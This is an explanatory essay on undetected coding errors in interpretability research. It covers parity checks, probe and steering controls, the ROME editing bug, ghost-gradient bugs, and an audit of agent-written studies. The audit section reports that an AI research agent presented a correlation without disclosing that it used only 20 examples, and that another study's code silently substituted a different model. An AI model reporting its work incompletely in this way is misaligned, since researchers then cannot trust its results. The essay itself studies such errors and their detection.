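In an **output parity** check, the researcher gives the same token IDs to two implementations of a model, usually their own and the Hugging Face version, and compares the logits. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* suggests tolerances. In float32 with the simplest attention routine, the largest difference is typically below 0.00005, and anything above 0.0001 is suspicious. In bfloat16, rounding can cause differences of up to 0.01.

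If it is unclear whether rounding or a bug caused the difference between the two versions, the researcher can run both in float64. Float64 has 29 more fraction bits than float32, so rounding errors shrink by a factor of 2²⁹, or about 500 million. A difference caused by a bug stays the same size.

TransformerLens recommends testing with a single token first, then five to ten, then longer texts. Most bugs in its adapters show up with one token, but a single token can't test how the model distributes attention. Each head has only one position to attend to and gives it a weight of 1 whatever the score, so faulty rotary embeddings would go undetected. The rounded positions in the early Gemma code would show up only in texts longer than 256 tokens.

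An **activation parity** check makes the same comparison for the vectors the study uses. The researcher compares a stored activation with the reference model's activation at the layer and word named in the claim. In float32 the two should be almost identical, and in bfloat16 they should differ by no more than about 1%.

If they don't match, the researcher can work upwards from the embeddings to find the first layer that differs. For example, if the embeddings differ, the code may have left out Gemma's embedding scale. If the queries, keys and values match but the attention output does not, the code may have split the heads incorrectly. The reference must not get its layer number from the study's code, because if that number is wrong, both will read the same wrong layer.

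### Putting an activation back

In an identity substitution test, the researcher records an activation, writes it back at the same place and measures the loss. The loss must match the model's normal value, which was about 3.3 for GPT-2 small in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. A higher loss suggests the code writes to the wrong place, loses precision or fails to undo a rescaling step. If the study rescales activations before an SAE, the test should include the rescaling and its reversal, but not the SAE.

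The loss will also be 3.3 if the hook never runs. A second run should therefore replace the activation with zeros, and the loss must rise.

Once both runs give the expected results, the researcher can insert the SAE's reconstruction and attribute any increase in loss to the SAE. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* recommends using this loss, instead of variance explained, to decide whether an SAE is good enough. In one test on Pythia-410M, an SAE explained 96.1% of the variance but raised the loss by about 76%. It had trained on only 10 million tokens and needed more, which was not apparent from the variance explained. In related tests, longer training greatly reduced the increase in loss.

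### Cases with a known answer

A known-answer test runs the pipeline on a case with an established result. The sentence about John and Mary is one such case for GPT-2 small. Earlier research identified three "name mover" heads that help the model produce the right name: heads 6 and 9 in layer 9, and head 0 in layer 10. Code that patches each head in turn should find large effects at these heads, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with their Murano library. If the code reports the first two heads in layer 10 and the third in layer 11, its layer numbers are probably off by one.

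A published result can itself be wrong, so some researchers use models built to contain a known circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) provides 84 such circuits with 163 labelled components. The designers built the models from known programs, then retrained them so that their weights resembled those of ordinary transformers. These models are useful for testing analysis code, but not for checking whether a script loads Gemma correctly.

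Researchers can also create a known answer. Suppose someone adds a large vector to the output of layer 6 in GPT-2. The change should first appear in entry 7 of Hugging Face's list of hidden states, which starts at entry 0. If the study's code labels that entry layer 7, its layer numbering is wrong.

### Controls for probes

To test a probe with shuffled labels, the researcher randomly reassigns the labels among the texts, then trains and scores the probe as before. Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. If it stays higher, information about the test labels may have leaked into training. The shuffle has to come before any step that uses the labels, such as choosing which activations to give the probe.

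Passing this test is not enough to show that the network's layers contributed anything. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained probes to recognise ten emotions and reported several controls:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the embeddings | 54.5% |
| Classifier using word frequencies, without the network | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

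The layer 11 probe beats guessing by 53.6 percentage points but beats the embedding probe by only 9.1. Only the smaller gain is evidence that the layers made the emotions easier to read.

*A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Leung trained probes to tell positive from negative adjectives in Gemma 3 1B, with 144 training prompts and 48 test prompts. No test adjective appeared in the training prompts. The probe was still 100% accurate on the embeddings, before any attention or feedforward block had run.

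Leung explains that words such as "glorious" and "wonderful" already have similar embeddings. The model does represent sentiment, but 100% probe accuracy at a later layer is not evidence that the layers computed it. Comparing the model with a random network would not have revealed this problem. The random network's embeddings for the two words would be unrelated, so a probe trained on one word would not generalise to the other. The trained model would easily beat this baseline even though its layers had added nothing the probe needed.

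For a second experiment, Leung chose a label that depends on two words together. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" count as positive, while "terrible" and "not wonderful" count as negative. A linear probe on averaged embeddings gives each word a score and adds them up. Let w, t and n be the scores for "wonderful", "terrible" and "not", including any constant. The probe would need

w > 0 and t + n > 0, but t < 0 and w + n < 0

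The first two conditions imply that w + t + n is positive, and the last two imply that it is negative, so no linear probe can satisfy all four. Accuracy was 50% on the embeddings, 73% after four layers and 100% after eight. Here the layers clearly did combine the words, but Leung notes that the probe doesn't show which parts of the model did it.

These results also show that one shuffle may not be enough. In the first experiment, the gap between accuracy with true and shuffled labels reached 73 points, so accuracy with shuffled labels was at most 27%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Prompts with similar wording probably received the same verdict, so a few unlucky labels affected many test examples. Averaging over several shuffles would be more reliable.

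The embedding control needs care when a probe reads only one token. In the study of repeated names, every vector comes from the final " to". If all sentences have the same length, their embeddings at that position are identical, so the probe must score 50%. A 50% score confirms that the code is reading the right token, but it doesn't show whether earlier words reveal the answer. A probe on the average embedding of the whole sentence can test that.

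### Random directions

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Almost any large vector will have some effect, so researchers compare the steering vector with random vectors of the same length. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors and keeps each one fixed across prompts. Drawing a new random vector for every prompt could hide large effects, because they might cancel out when averaged.

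One random vector is a weak control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction changed the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points compared with no steering. The steering vector still had a much larger effect, with results 23.7 points above the random direction's when it was added and 17.8 points below when it was subtracted. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which an effect must exceed those of 95% of random directions. The predicted effect passed in 180 of 185 runs.

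Matching the length may not be enough either. An earlier study found that SAE errors changed GPT-2's predictions much more than random changes of equal size. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) repeated the comparison with random vectors that followed the natural spread of the activations, and the gap generally shrank. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also used directions computed from shuffled labels and directions that disturbed unrelated answers as much as its steering vectors did. The steering vectors had an average effect of 0.124, while the effects of all the controls were close to zero.

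A steering vector can also outperform random vectors without being specific to its task. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found that a Llama model responded selectively to the vector for its task, while a Qwen model also responded to several other structured directions of the same size. Researchers who want to claim specificity should therefore also test vectors made for other tasks. For experiments that disable parts of a model, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends also disabling random parts of the same size for comparison.

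### A second implementation

The most thorough check is for someone else to rewrite the pipeline from the published description, without looking at the original code. Given the same texts, the two versions should produce the same numbers apart from rounding. If they don't, an explanation should account for both sets of results, as text length did in the dispute over Bloom's SAEs. This check can still miss an error that both versions share. In that dispute, both researchers had divided their squared errors by the width of the model.

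Reading the original code can reveal faults that tests of the results would miss. Within a day of the SAE release, someone pointed out a bug in its "ghost gradients", a training method meant to revive dead features. The method should apply an exponential function to a dead feature's input, but Bloom's code applied ReLU first. A dead feature's input is always negative, so ReLU turned it into 0 and the exponential was always 1. The encoder therefore received no training signal for reviving the feature.

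Bloom had also reduced the number of features, which by itself lowers the number of dead ones, so the method seemed to work. Evaluating the SAEs could not have exposed the bug, because the SAEs were still good and the mistake was in the explanation of why they had so few dead features.

### Errors and checks compared

The table shows which checks should expose each of nine errors. The entries follow from how the checks work, not from an experiment. They assume that the parity tests load the same model name as the study and that whoever writes the second implementation starts from the published claim. The known-answer test has to use the same code as the study.

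| Error | Output parity | Activation parity | Identity substitution | Known answer | Shuffled labels | Embedding probe | Random weights | Second implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model loaded instead of chat model | No | No | No | Perhaps | No | No | No | Yes |
| Soft-capping missing | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps | No | No | No | Perhaps |
| Token position off by one | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Perhaps | No | Yes |
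| Layer off by one | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Writing weights centred | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Perhaps |
| Activation written back in the wrong place | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Some labels in the wrong rows | No | No | No | Perhaps | No | No | No | Yes |
| Test labels leaked into training | No | No | No | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Words alone reveal the label | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Perhaps | No |

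**Output parity checks miss weight centring** because centring changes the residual stream but not the predictions. If only one version has a centred output matrix, a parity test on logits will fail, but a test on log probabilities will pass because the predictions are the same.

**A random-network baseline does not catch an off-by-one layer error** because a probe on the neighbouring layer of a trained model will usually still beat the same probe on a random network. Beating the baseline can support the claim that training produced the information, but not that a particular layer produced it.

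**Identity substitution passes even when the code replaces the wrong layer.** Replacing an activation with itself leaves the output unchanged at every layer. The test fails only if the code reads from one place and writes to another, or changes the vector in between.

**Few checks detect that the wrong model was loaded.** If the study and the reference both load the base model by mistake, all their numbers will agree. Comparing the model's loss with a published value, as in the Mistral-7B example, is an easy extra check.

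### Finding a planted layer error

Suppose a researcher plants an error in a probe study of GPT-2 small. The code should read the output of layer 6, which is entry 7 of the hidden states, but it reads entry 6. The probe's true accuracy is 74% after layer 5 and 91% after layer 6. Because of the error, the study reports 74% after layer 6 and 91% after layer 7, so it attributes the improvement to layer 7 instead of layer 6.

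These are the checks in rough order of cost, with invented results:

| Check | Work required | Result | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array shapes | Seconds | 768 numbers per vector, as expected | No |
| Identity substitution | Two short runs | Loss of 3.3, and much higher with zeros | No |
| Output parity | A few prompts | Largest logit difference of 0.00003 | No |
| Activation parity | A few prompts and a separate hook | 30% difference from layer 6's output | Yes |
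| Shuffled labels | Several new probes | 50% accuracy | No |
| Embedding probe | One new probe | 50% accuracy | No |
| Random weights | 20 networks and new caches | At most 55%, compared with 74% | No |
| Second implementation | Several days | 91% after layer 6 instead of 74% | Yes |

The fourth check, activation parity, finds the error. The researcher can then compare the stored vector with the neighbouring layers and find that it exactly matches the output of layer 5. Without this check, the researcher could run 20 random networks, see the trained model beat them all and become more confident in the wrong layer.

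Adding a known vector to layer 6's output would also have exposed the error, in a single run. Finding the name mover heads might not have exposed it, because a known-answer test checks only the code it runs, and the code that patches heads may not use the hidden states.

### What current tools automate

The nnterp library runs four quick tests when it loads a model. According to Dumas, they check that outputs have the expected shapes, that attention weights add up to 1, that interventions change the output, and that skipping layers preserves causality. The tests caught the tuple bug from Transformers 4.54 on the first day. A shape test is well suited to that bug, which can give code an array of the wrong shape.

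Dumas describes nnterp's tests as "sanity checks rather than formal correctness guarantees" and warns that they may miss subtle bugs, such as a hook on the wrong module. The library's *Model Validation & Testing* adds that a model may change its attention weights after the library has read them. The library warns users when their dependency versions are untested. Its tests can't detect that a researcher asked for the wrong layer or the base model by mistake, since both have valid shapes and respond to interventions.

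Murano deals with the connections between steps. Each step, such as recording or patching, declares which results it needs and which it produces. It also gives parts of a model standard addresses, such as L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1 for the query vector of head 3 in layer 5 at the last token. These addresses make it harder to confuse layers when passing results between tools, and easier for a reader to see what the study examined.

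Before each step, Murano checks that the required inputs exist and have the declared types. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, it does not check whether a step's output matches its declared type. Users can also validate a whole pipeline before running it, but this check assumes that they are starting without earlier results. If they continue from existing results, an error may appear only after some steps have run.

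An activation from layer 5 has the same type as one from layer 6, so these checks can't catch an off-by-one layer error. Token positions still depend on tokenisation and padding. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not measure whether researchers make fewer mistakes with Murano.

TransformerLens has a verification suite that automates parity tests, comparing each model adapter with the Hugging Face version. Larson says the results feed into a public list of supported models. Other stages of the suite test hooks, weight processing and text generation. The suite can show that the library handles a model correctly, but it won't catch an error in a researcher's own script, such as requesting the wrong layer.

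### Planting bugs to test the checks

In mutation testing, software engineers plant bugs on purpose to find out how good their tests are. *DeepMutation* (2018) applied this method to neural networks by planting faults in training data, training programs and trained models. An interpretability team could introduce the errors from the table into a working pipeline, one at a time, and record which checks fail. This would replace the reasoning behind the table with measurements for that pipeline.

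The planted bugs should resemble real mistakes. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) examines whether such bugs do. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent plant bugs in machine learning code, then identified which ones lowered performance. Silent bugs need a different standard, because an off-by-one layer error might barely change a probe's accuracy or even improve it. A team that kept only the bugs that lowered performance would discard some of the most useful cases.

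Wu and colleagues then asked other agents to repair the code. The best success rate fell from 95% with one bug to 9% in the hardest group, which had about 50 bugs per project. An agent that fixes each bug independently with 95% probability would fix all 50 about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰), so the fall doesn't show that the individual bugs were harder to fix. Planting one bug at a time makes it easier to see what each check can detect. It also helps to run every check on the unmodified pipeline, because a check that fails there too may be giving a false alarm.

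## Have findings from faulty code spread to other work?

Two coding faults from recent years are documented well enough to follow. In the first, a method for editing facts in language models broke the models, and several groups studied the breakage before anyone traced it to the code. The second involved ghost gradients, the SAE training method that Joseph Bloom and at least one other person implemented incorrectly.

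### How ROME edits a fact

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method that came out of interpretability research, changes one fact that a language model has learned, such as who is president of the United States. Meng, Bau and colleagues, who published it in 2022, used a form of activation patching to find the feedforward block where the model seemed to retrieve the fact. They treated that block's second weight matrix, W, as a look-up table. The block's first layer turns the subject, "the United States", into a vector k called the key, and W turns the key into a vector called the value, which holds what the model has learned about the subject.

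To insert a new fact, ROME searches for a value v that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes W so that the key produces v:

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C describes how keys vary in a sample of Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ steers the change away from directions that many other keys share. Multiplying Ŵ by k shows that the edit works, because the denominator cancels and leaves Wk + (v − Wk) = v.

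The model should give the new answer in any context, so ROME places several random texts in front of the prompt and averages the resulting keys. Call this average k̄ and the key for the prompt alone k₀. The formula requires k̄ throughout. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the released code used k₀ in two of the places:

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀk₀)

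The denominator behaves like a squared length and is always positive when both positions use the same key, but with two different keys it behaves like a dot product, which is close to zero when the vectors are nearly at right angles. If we ignore C and set k̄ = (3, 1), the correct denominator is 3² + 1² = 10. If k₀ is similar, say (2.8, 1.2), the code divides by 9.6 instead, and the change to W is about 4% too large. If k₀ is (−0.3, 0.94), the code divides by 0.04, and the change is 250 times the correct size.

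### Disabling edits

In January 2024, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli reported that some single ROME edits suddenly left a model unable to do other tasks, recall facts from earlier edits or accept new edits. They called these "disabling edits". Hu and colleagues observed the same thing in a February paper on a new editing method, WilKE. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (February 2024) found that a single ROME edit could break each of the three models it tested. It counted a model as broken if its perplexity rose above 1,000. The paper's test set, HardCF, contains the facts whose edits broke a model.

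The breakage with ROME came from faulty code, but these papers treated it as a risk of editing models. That was reasonable, since *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* also found frequent breakage with another method, KN.

*Rebuilding ROME* appeared in March 2024. Two of its three authors had reported the disabling edits in January. They first looked for a cause in ROME's mathematics and found none, then compared the code with the formula. They wrote two corrected versions. One, r-ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere, as the formula requires, and the other, p-ROME, uses the bare key everywhere.

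They tested all three versions with 5,000 facts on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They first made each edit on a fresh copy of the model, then made all 5,000 on the same copy:

| Edits | Version | New fact learned | Learned in paraphrases | Unrelated facts kept | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copies | Original ROME | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 | 89.3 |
| Separate copies | r-ROME | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 | 92.2 |
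| Separate copies | p-ROME | 99.9 | 97.0 | 80.0 | 91.4 |
| Same copy | Original ROME | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| Same copy | r-ROME | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |
| Same copy | p-ROME | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 | 75.6 |

Each of the first three scores is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, where the two answers are the old and the new. A model that had lost all its knowledge would score about 50. After 5,000 edits to the same copy of GPT-J, the original code left the model not far above 50, while r-ROME still scored 80.2 overall.

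The correction eliminated the sudden collapse, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the model still gets worse as edits accumulate. With r-ROME, the score for unrelated facts fell from 80.6 after single edits to 59.5 after 5,000.

The results for separate edits show how the fault could go unnoticed. On GPT-J, the original code's overall score was only 2.9 points below r-ROME's. On GPT-2 XL, it scored highest of the three, at 89.4 compared with 89.2 for r-ROME and 87.2 for p-ROME, so a developer who chose between the versions by that score would have kept the bug.

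The most obvious test of an edit is to ask the model about the edited fact with the prompt used for the edit, and this test could not reveal the fault. Multiplying the faulty Ŵ by k₀ gives Wk₀ + (v − Wk₀), which is again exactly v, so the edit works on that prompt. The code fails the same check on k̄, the key that the formula was meant to change. In the example with the tiny denominator, W's output for k̄ changes by 250 times the intended amount.

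Disabling edits were also rare. The success rates in the second diagnosis are consistent with a set of 85 facts whose edits disable GPT-J, out of the 21,919 in CounterFact, which both groups used. That is about 0.4%, too few to change an average much. But repeatedly editing the same model would produce a disabling edit after about 260 edits on average, and 5,000 edits would include around 19. This explains why researchers noticed the collapse when they started making long series of edits.

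### Why only some facts broke the model

Gupta and colleagues identified the faulty line but did not explain why it was harmless for most facts. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), whose group had produced *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* in February, found the same inconsistency independently. They explained why it was usually harmless in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, which went online on 17 June and later appeared at a conference as *The Fall of ROME*.

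They compared the edits that broke a model with 1,000 ordinary ones, then replaced every bare key with the averaged one:

| Model | Denominator, ordinary edits | Denominator, breaking edits | Perplexity before editing | Perplexity after a breaking edit, original code | Same edits, corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 68.8 | 26,085 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 49.0 | 25,909 | 51.8 |
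| Llama 2 7B | 2.63 | 0.01 | 33.2 | 10,575 | 33.2 |

The denominators are averages, and the perplexities after editing are the worst in each set. The numerators differed far less than the denominators. For GPT-2 XL, they averaged 169 for the edits that broke the model and 80 for the others, so nearly all of the difference came from dividing by 0.04.

In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, almost every edit that broke the model had a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. The experiments on massive activations showed that many models process position 0 differently from all other positions. The bare key of such a subject came from position 0. A random prefix moved the subject to a later position, where its key looked normal, so the two keys pointed in very different directions. When Yang and colleagues put random text in front of these prompts, the bare keys became normal too.

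Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3 avoid the problem because their tokenisers put a BOS token at position 0. All three collapsed on such facts when Yang and colleagues removed that token. Another 21 edits, all with subjects ending in a full stop, also broke Llama 2. The corrected code fixed those too, but nobody explained why they had failed.

So a mistake in the formula's code caused visible damage only when combined with a particular choice about tokens. If the original experiments had added a BOS token to every GPT-2 prompt, as TransformerLens does by default, the mistake would probably have broken very few models and might still be unknown.

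ROME also still had a real limitation after the correction. On the facts that used to break GPT-2 XL, the corrected code made the model give the new answer only 5% of the time, compared with over 90% for ordinary facts. The rate was 31% for GPT-J and 19% for Llama 2. The code now changes W's response to the averaged key, but the test prompt still produces the bare key. Yang and colleagues raised the success rates to between 91 and 100% by also putting a random prefix in front of the test prompt, but success on paraphrases remained low, at 17 to 33%.

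The abstract describes this as a solution that prevents collapse while keeping edits effective, but that holds only for users who add the prefix whenever they ask about the fact. The original claim was that ROME could not edit certain facts without breaking the model. With the corrected code, ROME leaves the model intact but usually fails to edit those facts.

### What others had built on ROME

The artefact shaped at least three papers in early 2024, as well as HardCF, a set of facts that once triggered the fault. HardCF was still useful, since Yang and colleagues used it to find the cause, but it is misleading as a list of facts that are inherently hard to edit safely.

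Gupta and colleagues describe ROME as widely used in interpretability and in unlearning, which tries to remove information from a model. They cite three examples of such work but do not examine whether the fault affected them. The fault probably would not have affected a study that made one edit at a time to a subject in the middle of a sentence.

The faulty code can also skew comparisons, because researchers who propose a new editing method usually test it against ROME. After single edits on GPT-J, the faulty code preserved 4.8 percentage points fewer unrelated facts than r-ROME. Only 0.4% of edits were disabling, which can explain only a small part of that gap, so ordinary edits were also somewhat worse than they should have been. On GPT-2 XL the gap was only 0.6 points. After long series of edits on GPT-J, the faulty code's overall score was 23 points lower than r-ROME's. A new method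 that beat the faulty code by 20 points in that setting might therefore have lost to ROME as originally described.

Not all reports of collapse stem from this fault. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, a later conference paper, argues that in weight editing generally, small changes to the weights can spread along fragile directions in a model's activations and ruin its reasoning.

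### Did later papers use the corrected code?

*Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) tested both ROME and r-ROME on three newer models. On one of them, the two had almost identical results on every measure. This is not very surprising, because the test used ZsRE, a collection of questions. The subject of a question rarely comes first, so the bare key is usually normal and the two versions make nearly the same edit.

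The table in that paper lists ROME and r-ROME as separate methods, alongside others such as MEMIT, and the name "ROME" still refers to the code with the bug. A researcher reading the table may take r-ROME for an optional improvement rather than a correction.

Many researchers get ROME from EasyEdit, a library of editing methods. In *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*, Akshat Gupta asked its maintainers to adopt the correction. They agreed but were busy with a conference deadline. Gupta submitted the code, later asked again, and heard that the work would resume after 22 May. An online demo of the library, zjunlp's *EasyEdit*, contains a copy of the ROME code from around May 2024, two months after the first diagnosis. That copy still takes one of the keys from the prompt without a prefix, and its files had not changed a year later.

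On 19 November 2024, EasyEdit announced new results for a table in a survey of knowledge editing, partly because the maintainers had fixed "computational bugs" related to ROME and MEMIT. The announcement does not specify the bugs. If the mixed keys were among them, the correction reached the survey's table eight months after the first diagnosis.

It is hard to tell which version of the ROME code other papers used. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) prints the formula with the same key throughout, but so did the original ROME paper, whose code didn't match the formula. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) names its baseline only as the "ROME framework". The paper edits a fact, then tests the model on questions whose answers should follow from that fact, and suggests that low scores may mean the edit disrupted the model's logical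 coherence. If the paper used the original code, the fault could also have lowered the scores, so the version matters to its conclusion.

### Ghost gradients at three groups

The second case moved much faster. Dead features tend to stay dead during SAE training because ReLU blocks the gradient that would revive them. One remedy, resampling, periodically gives dead features new weights aimed at activations that the SAE reconstructs badly.

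Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024) proposed ghost gradients as a better remedy for dead features. The method treats a feature as dead if it has not activated for 2 million tokens. It runs the dead features through the SAE separately, with an exponential function in place of ReLU. An extra loss term then pushes their combined output towards the part of the activation that the other features failed to reconstruct. Anthropic reported very few dead features, often none, and results at least as good as with resampling.

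Bloom learned of the method within days and released the GPT-2 SAEs on 2 February, with the misplaced ReLU described earlier. In the announcement, Bloom credited ghost gradients and two other changes with reducing training from about 20 hours to 3. But Bloom had also reduced the number of features from 50,000 to 25,000 and the number of tokens from 1 billion to 300 million. If training time is proportional to both, these reductions alone would make it 6.7 times shorter, which accounts for the entire difference. Bloom later found that a correct version of ghost gradients did reduce the number of dead features.

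The same month, Anthropic reported a different bug in its own code. For an initial period of training, the program marked every feature as dead and applied ghost gradients to all of them. Removing the bug made the training loss worse. The researchers also reported that ghost gradients helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in first tests on larger ones.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team later proposed an explanation in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, dated 19 April. Anthropic's formula gives each dead feature a push inversely proportional to the number of dead features. If 16 of an SAE's 16,000 features are dead, each dead feature gets a push 1,000 times as strong as if all 16,000 counted as dead. The team saw no reason why a feature should need a stronger push when fewer others are dead. Anthropic's bug may have helped by making the number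 of supposedly dead features very large, which weakened each push.

The team tested this by multiplying the extra loss by the share of features that are dead. In the example, that share is 0.001, which cancels the factor of 1,000. With the original formula, results improved steadily as they treated all features as dead for longer, up to 100,000 steps. With the rescaled formula, the length of this period made almost no difference. These results fit the explanation well, although Google DeepMind calls the explanation a conjecture.

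In experiments on models from one layer up to Pythia-2.8B, the original ghost gradients usually did worse than resampling, and the rescaled version did about as well. The team saw no strong reason to switch. Training sometimes failed when a feature wrongly marked as dead received a large input, because the exponential function made it enormous (an input of 10 becomes about 22,000). This happened more often when the program treated all features as dead, so Anthropic's bug, though helpful, also made failed training more likely.

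By then, Anthropic had already lost interest in ghost gradients. In March, it wrote that after bug fixes and other changes to its training, several earlier interventions no longer brought meaningful improvements. Ghost gradients were evidently among them, because Anthropic added a line to its January and February notes on the method saying that the team's views had changed and pointing to the March update. A later training recipe on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes these notes, uses neither ghost gradients nor resampling, because fewer than 1% of features are dead at the end of training.

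The January result may still have been right. Ghost gradients may have helped with the training code Anthropic used at the time by compensating for other problems in it. A team whose code did not have those problems would have gained less from the method.

Anthropic's February update also recommended setting β₁ to 0. This setting controls how much the training algorithm carries over from earlier steps. Anthropic changed its mind in March, and its later recipe uses the common value of 0.9. In its April summary, Google DeepMind wrote that it had tried ideas from the February update and now set β₁ to 0. However, DeepMind had tested this value on its own SAEs, where it sometimes helped and otherwise made no difference.

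### How corrections travel

| Fault | When the method or code appeared | When someone reported the fault | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed keys in ROME | 2022 | March 2024 | Models collapsed |
| ReLU before the exponential in Bloom's code | 2 February 2024 | Within a day | A reader noticed it |
| All features marked as dead at Anthropic | January 2024 | February 2024 | Anthropic reported it |

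Once researchers started looking for a cause, they found it within weeks or months. They named ROME's disabling edits in January 2024 and explained them in March. But the method had been public since 2022, so others had long been able to build on the faulty code.

The corrections also reached readers in different ways. Anthropic added its notices to the original posts, and Bloom put the correction at the top of the announcement, so anyone who follows an old link will see them. Gupta and Yang published their findings in new papers, so someone who reads only the 2022 paper finds a correct formula and no warning about the code. OpenAI's notice about the GELU error is in the code repository, where people who reuse the activation values may not look.

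Even a well-placed correction doesn't prevent others from making new mistakes. *A note on ghost grads*, an unsigned explanation of the method, describes another bug, which its author had seen in a couple of independent implementations. The dead features should reproduce the missing part of the activation, x − x̂. These implementations added the decoder bias b to the dead features' output, although x̂ already contains it. Training therefore pushed the features towards x − x̂ − b, partly to cancel the extra bias.

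All of these faults have a fix that users can adopt. The continued use of a weak method is a separate problem. Guided backpropagation produced the same maps after Adebayo and colleagues randomised an image classifier, but its code does what its designers intended, so there is no corrected version to switch to. Papers that rely on its maps of ordinary photographs may spread a poor explanation but not a bug, so counting them would not show how far faulty code spreads.

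These cases cannot show how many faults remain undiscovered, because each fault was found under conditions that made it easier to find. ROME's fault made whole models collapse, and Bloom's code was public on the day of the announcement. If ROME's denominator had always been 4% too small instead of occasionally close to zero, every edit would have been slightly too strong, no model would have collapsed, and researchers would have had little reason to compare the code with the formula.

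## How common are these errors, and do AI research agents add to them?

Nobody appears to have surveyed how often silent errors occur in interpretability research. The closest evidence comes from audits, which rerun and check a set of studies, and from attempts to repeat published results. Much of this work involves AI agents, language models that plan a task, write and run code, and use the output to decide what to do next. Agents now carry out some interpretability studies and audit others.

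### An audit of 30 studies

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) audited 30 studies with MechEvalAgent, an evaluator they built on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Human researchers had published 10 of the studies. An agent produced the other 20 for the audit, 10 repeating known results and 10 addressing open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm.

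MechEvalAgent reads each study's plan, code and report, runs the code and answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A fresh session then repeats the experiment without seeing the report, so it can't copy the original numbers, and another agent checks whether the results agree to within 5%. For the human-written studies, the researchers took the plan from the published paper.

| Problem | Share of the 30 studies |
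|---|---|
| At least one failed check on reproducibility | Over 90% |
| At least one failed check on coherence | 80% |
| No adequate measure of statistical uncertainty | 80% |
| Plan and code do not match | 23.3% |
| Key choices or conclusions lack justification | 23.3% |
| Effect too small to support the conclusion | 6.7% |

None of these figures is a rate of silent errors. The reproducibility checks also cover crashes, missing packages and repeated blocks of code. The mismatch figure (seven studies) includes missing code. For example, one human-written paper on removing concepts from models reports probing results and tests against attacks, but its repository has no code for either, though the results may still be correct. But a study whose plan and code both name the wrong layer would pass the mismatch check.

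The scoring rule also raises the failure rates. The researchers ran each evaluation three times and counted a check as failed if any run failed it. If a check gives a false alarm 5% of the time, three independent runs will produce at least one false alarm 14% of the time. With only 30 studies, a mismatch rate of 23.3% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 41%, even if the studies were a random sample.

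A few of the findings are close to silent errors. In a study of how a model completes acronyms, the agent reported evaluating its circuit with a correlation between logits, but did not mention that its code used only the first 20 examples. The agent reported a correlation of 0.66, while MechEvalAgent got 0.72 on the full data set. The human checker did not notice the problem. If this is an ordinary correlation across examples, a sample of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.85, so the conclusion may hold, but the figure is much less certain than it looks.

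In another study, the reported score for a neuron, +0.13, came from a single translation task instead of the average over all tasks. Only the human checker caught this error. A third study's code switched to GPT-2 Medium if the intended model failed to load. Fallbacks like this are risky because the code keeps running with a different model instead of stopping with an error message.

### How much did the audit miss?

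Three of the paper's authors checked the studies by hand with the same list. One person checked each study, which took 2.2 hours on average. Their verdicts matched MechEvalAgent's more than 80% of the time. Agreement was much lower when Bai and colleagues gave the evaluator the same files but did not let it run the code.

The human checkers found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others, or 118 in total. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same formula gives a rough total here:

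87 × 118 / 67 ≈ 153

Together, the two searches found 138 failures, which would leave about 15 undetected if the searches were independent and all the failures were real. Errors that are hard for a person to see are probably often hard for an agent to see too, which would make the true number higher. But some of the 51 extra failures may be false alarms, since people and the agent agreed on whether code was redundant in only 30 to 40% of cases.

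According to the paper's appendix, MechEvalAgent alone found 4.57 issues per study, which would make 137 issues in total instead of 51. The two searches together found almost exactly 137, so the appendix figure is probably for both searches and mislabelled as MechEvalAgent's alone.

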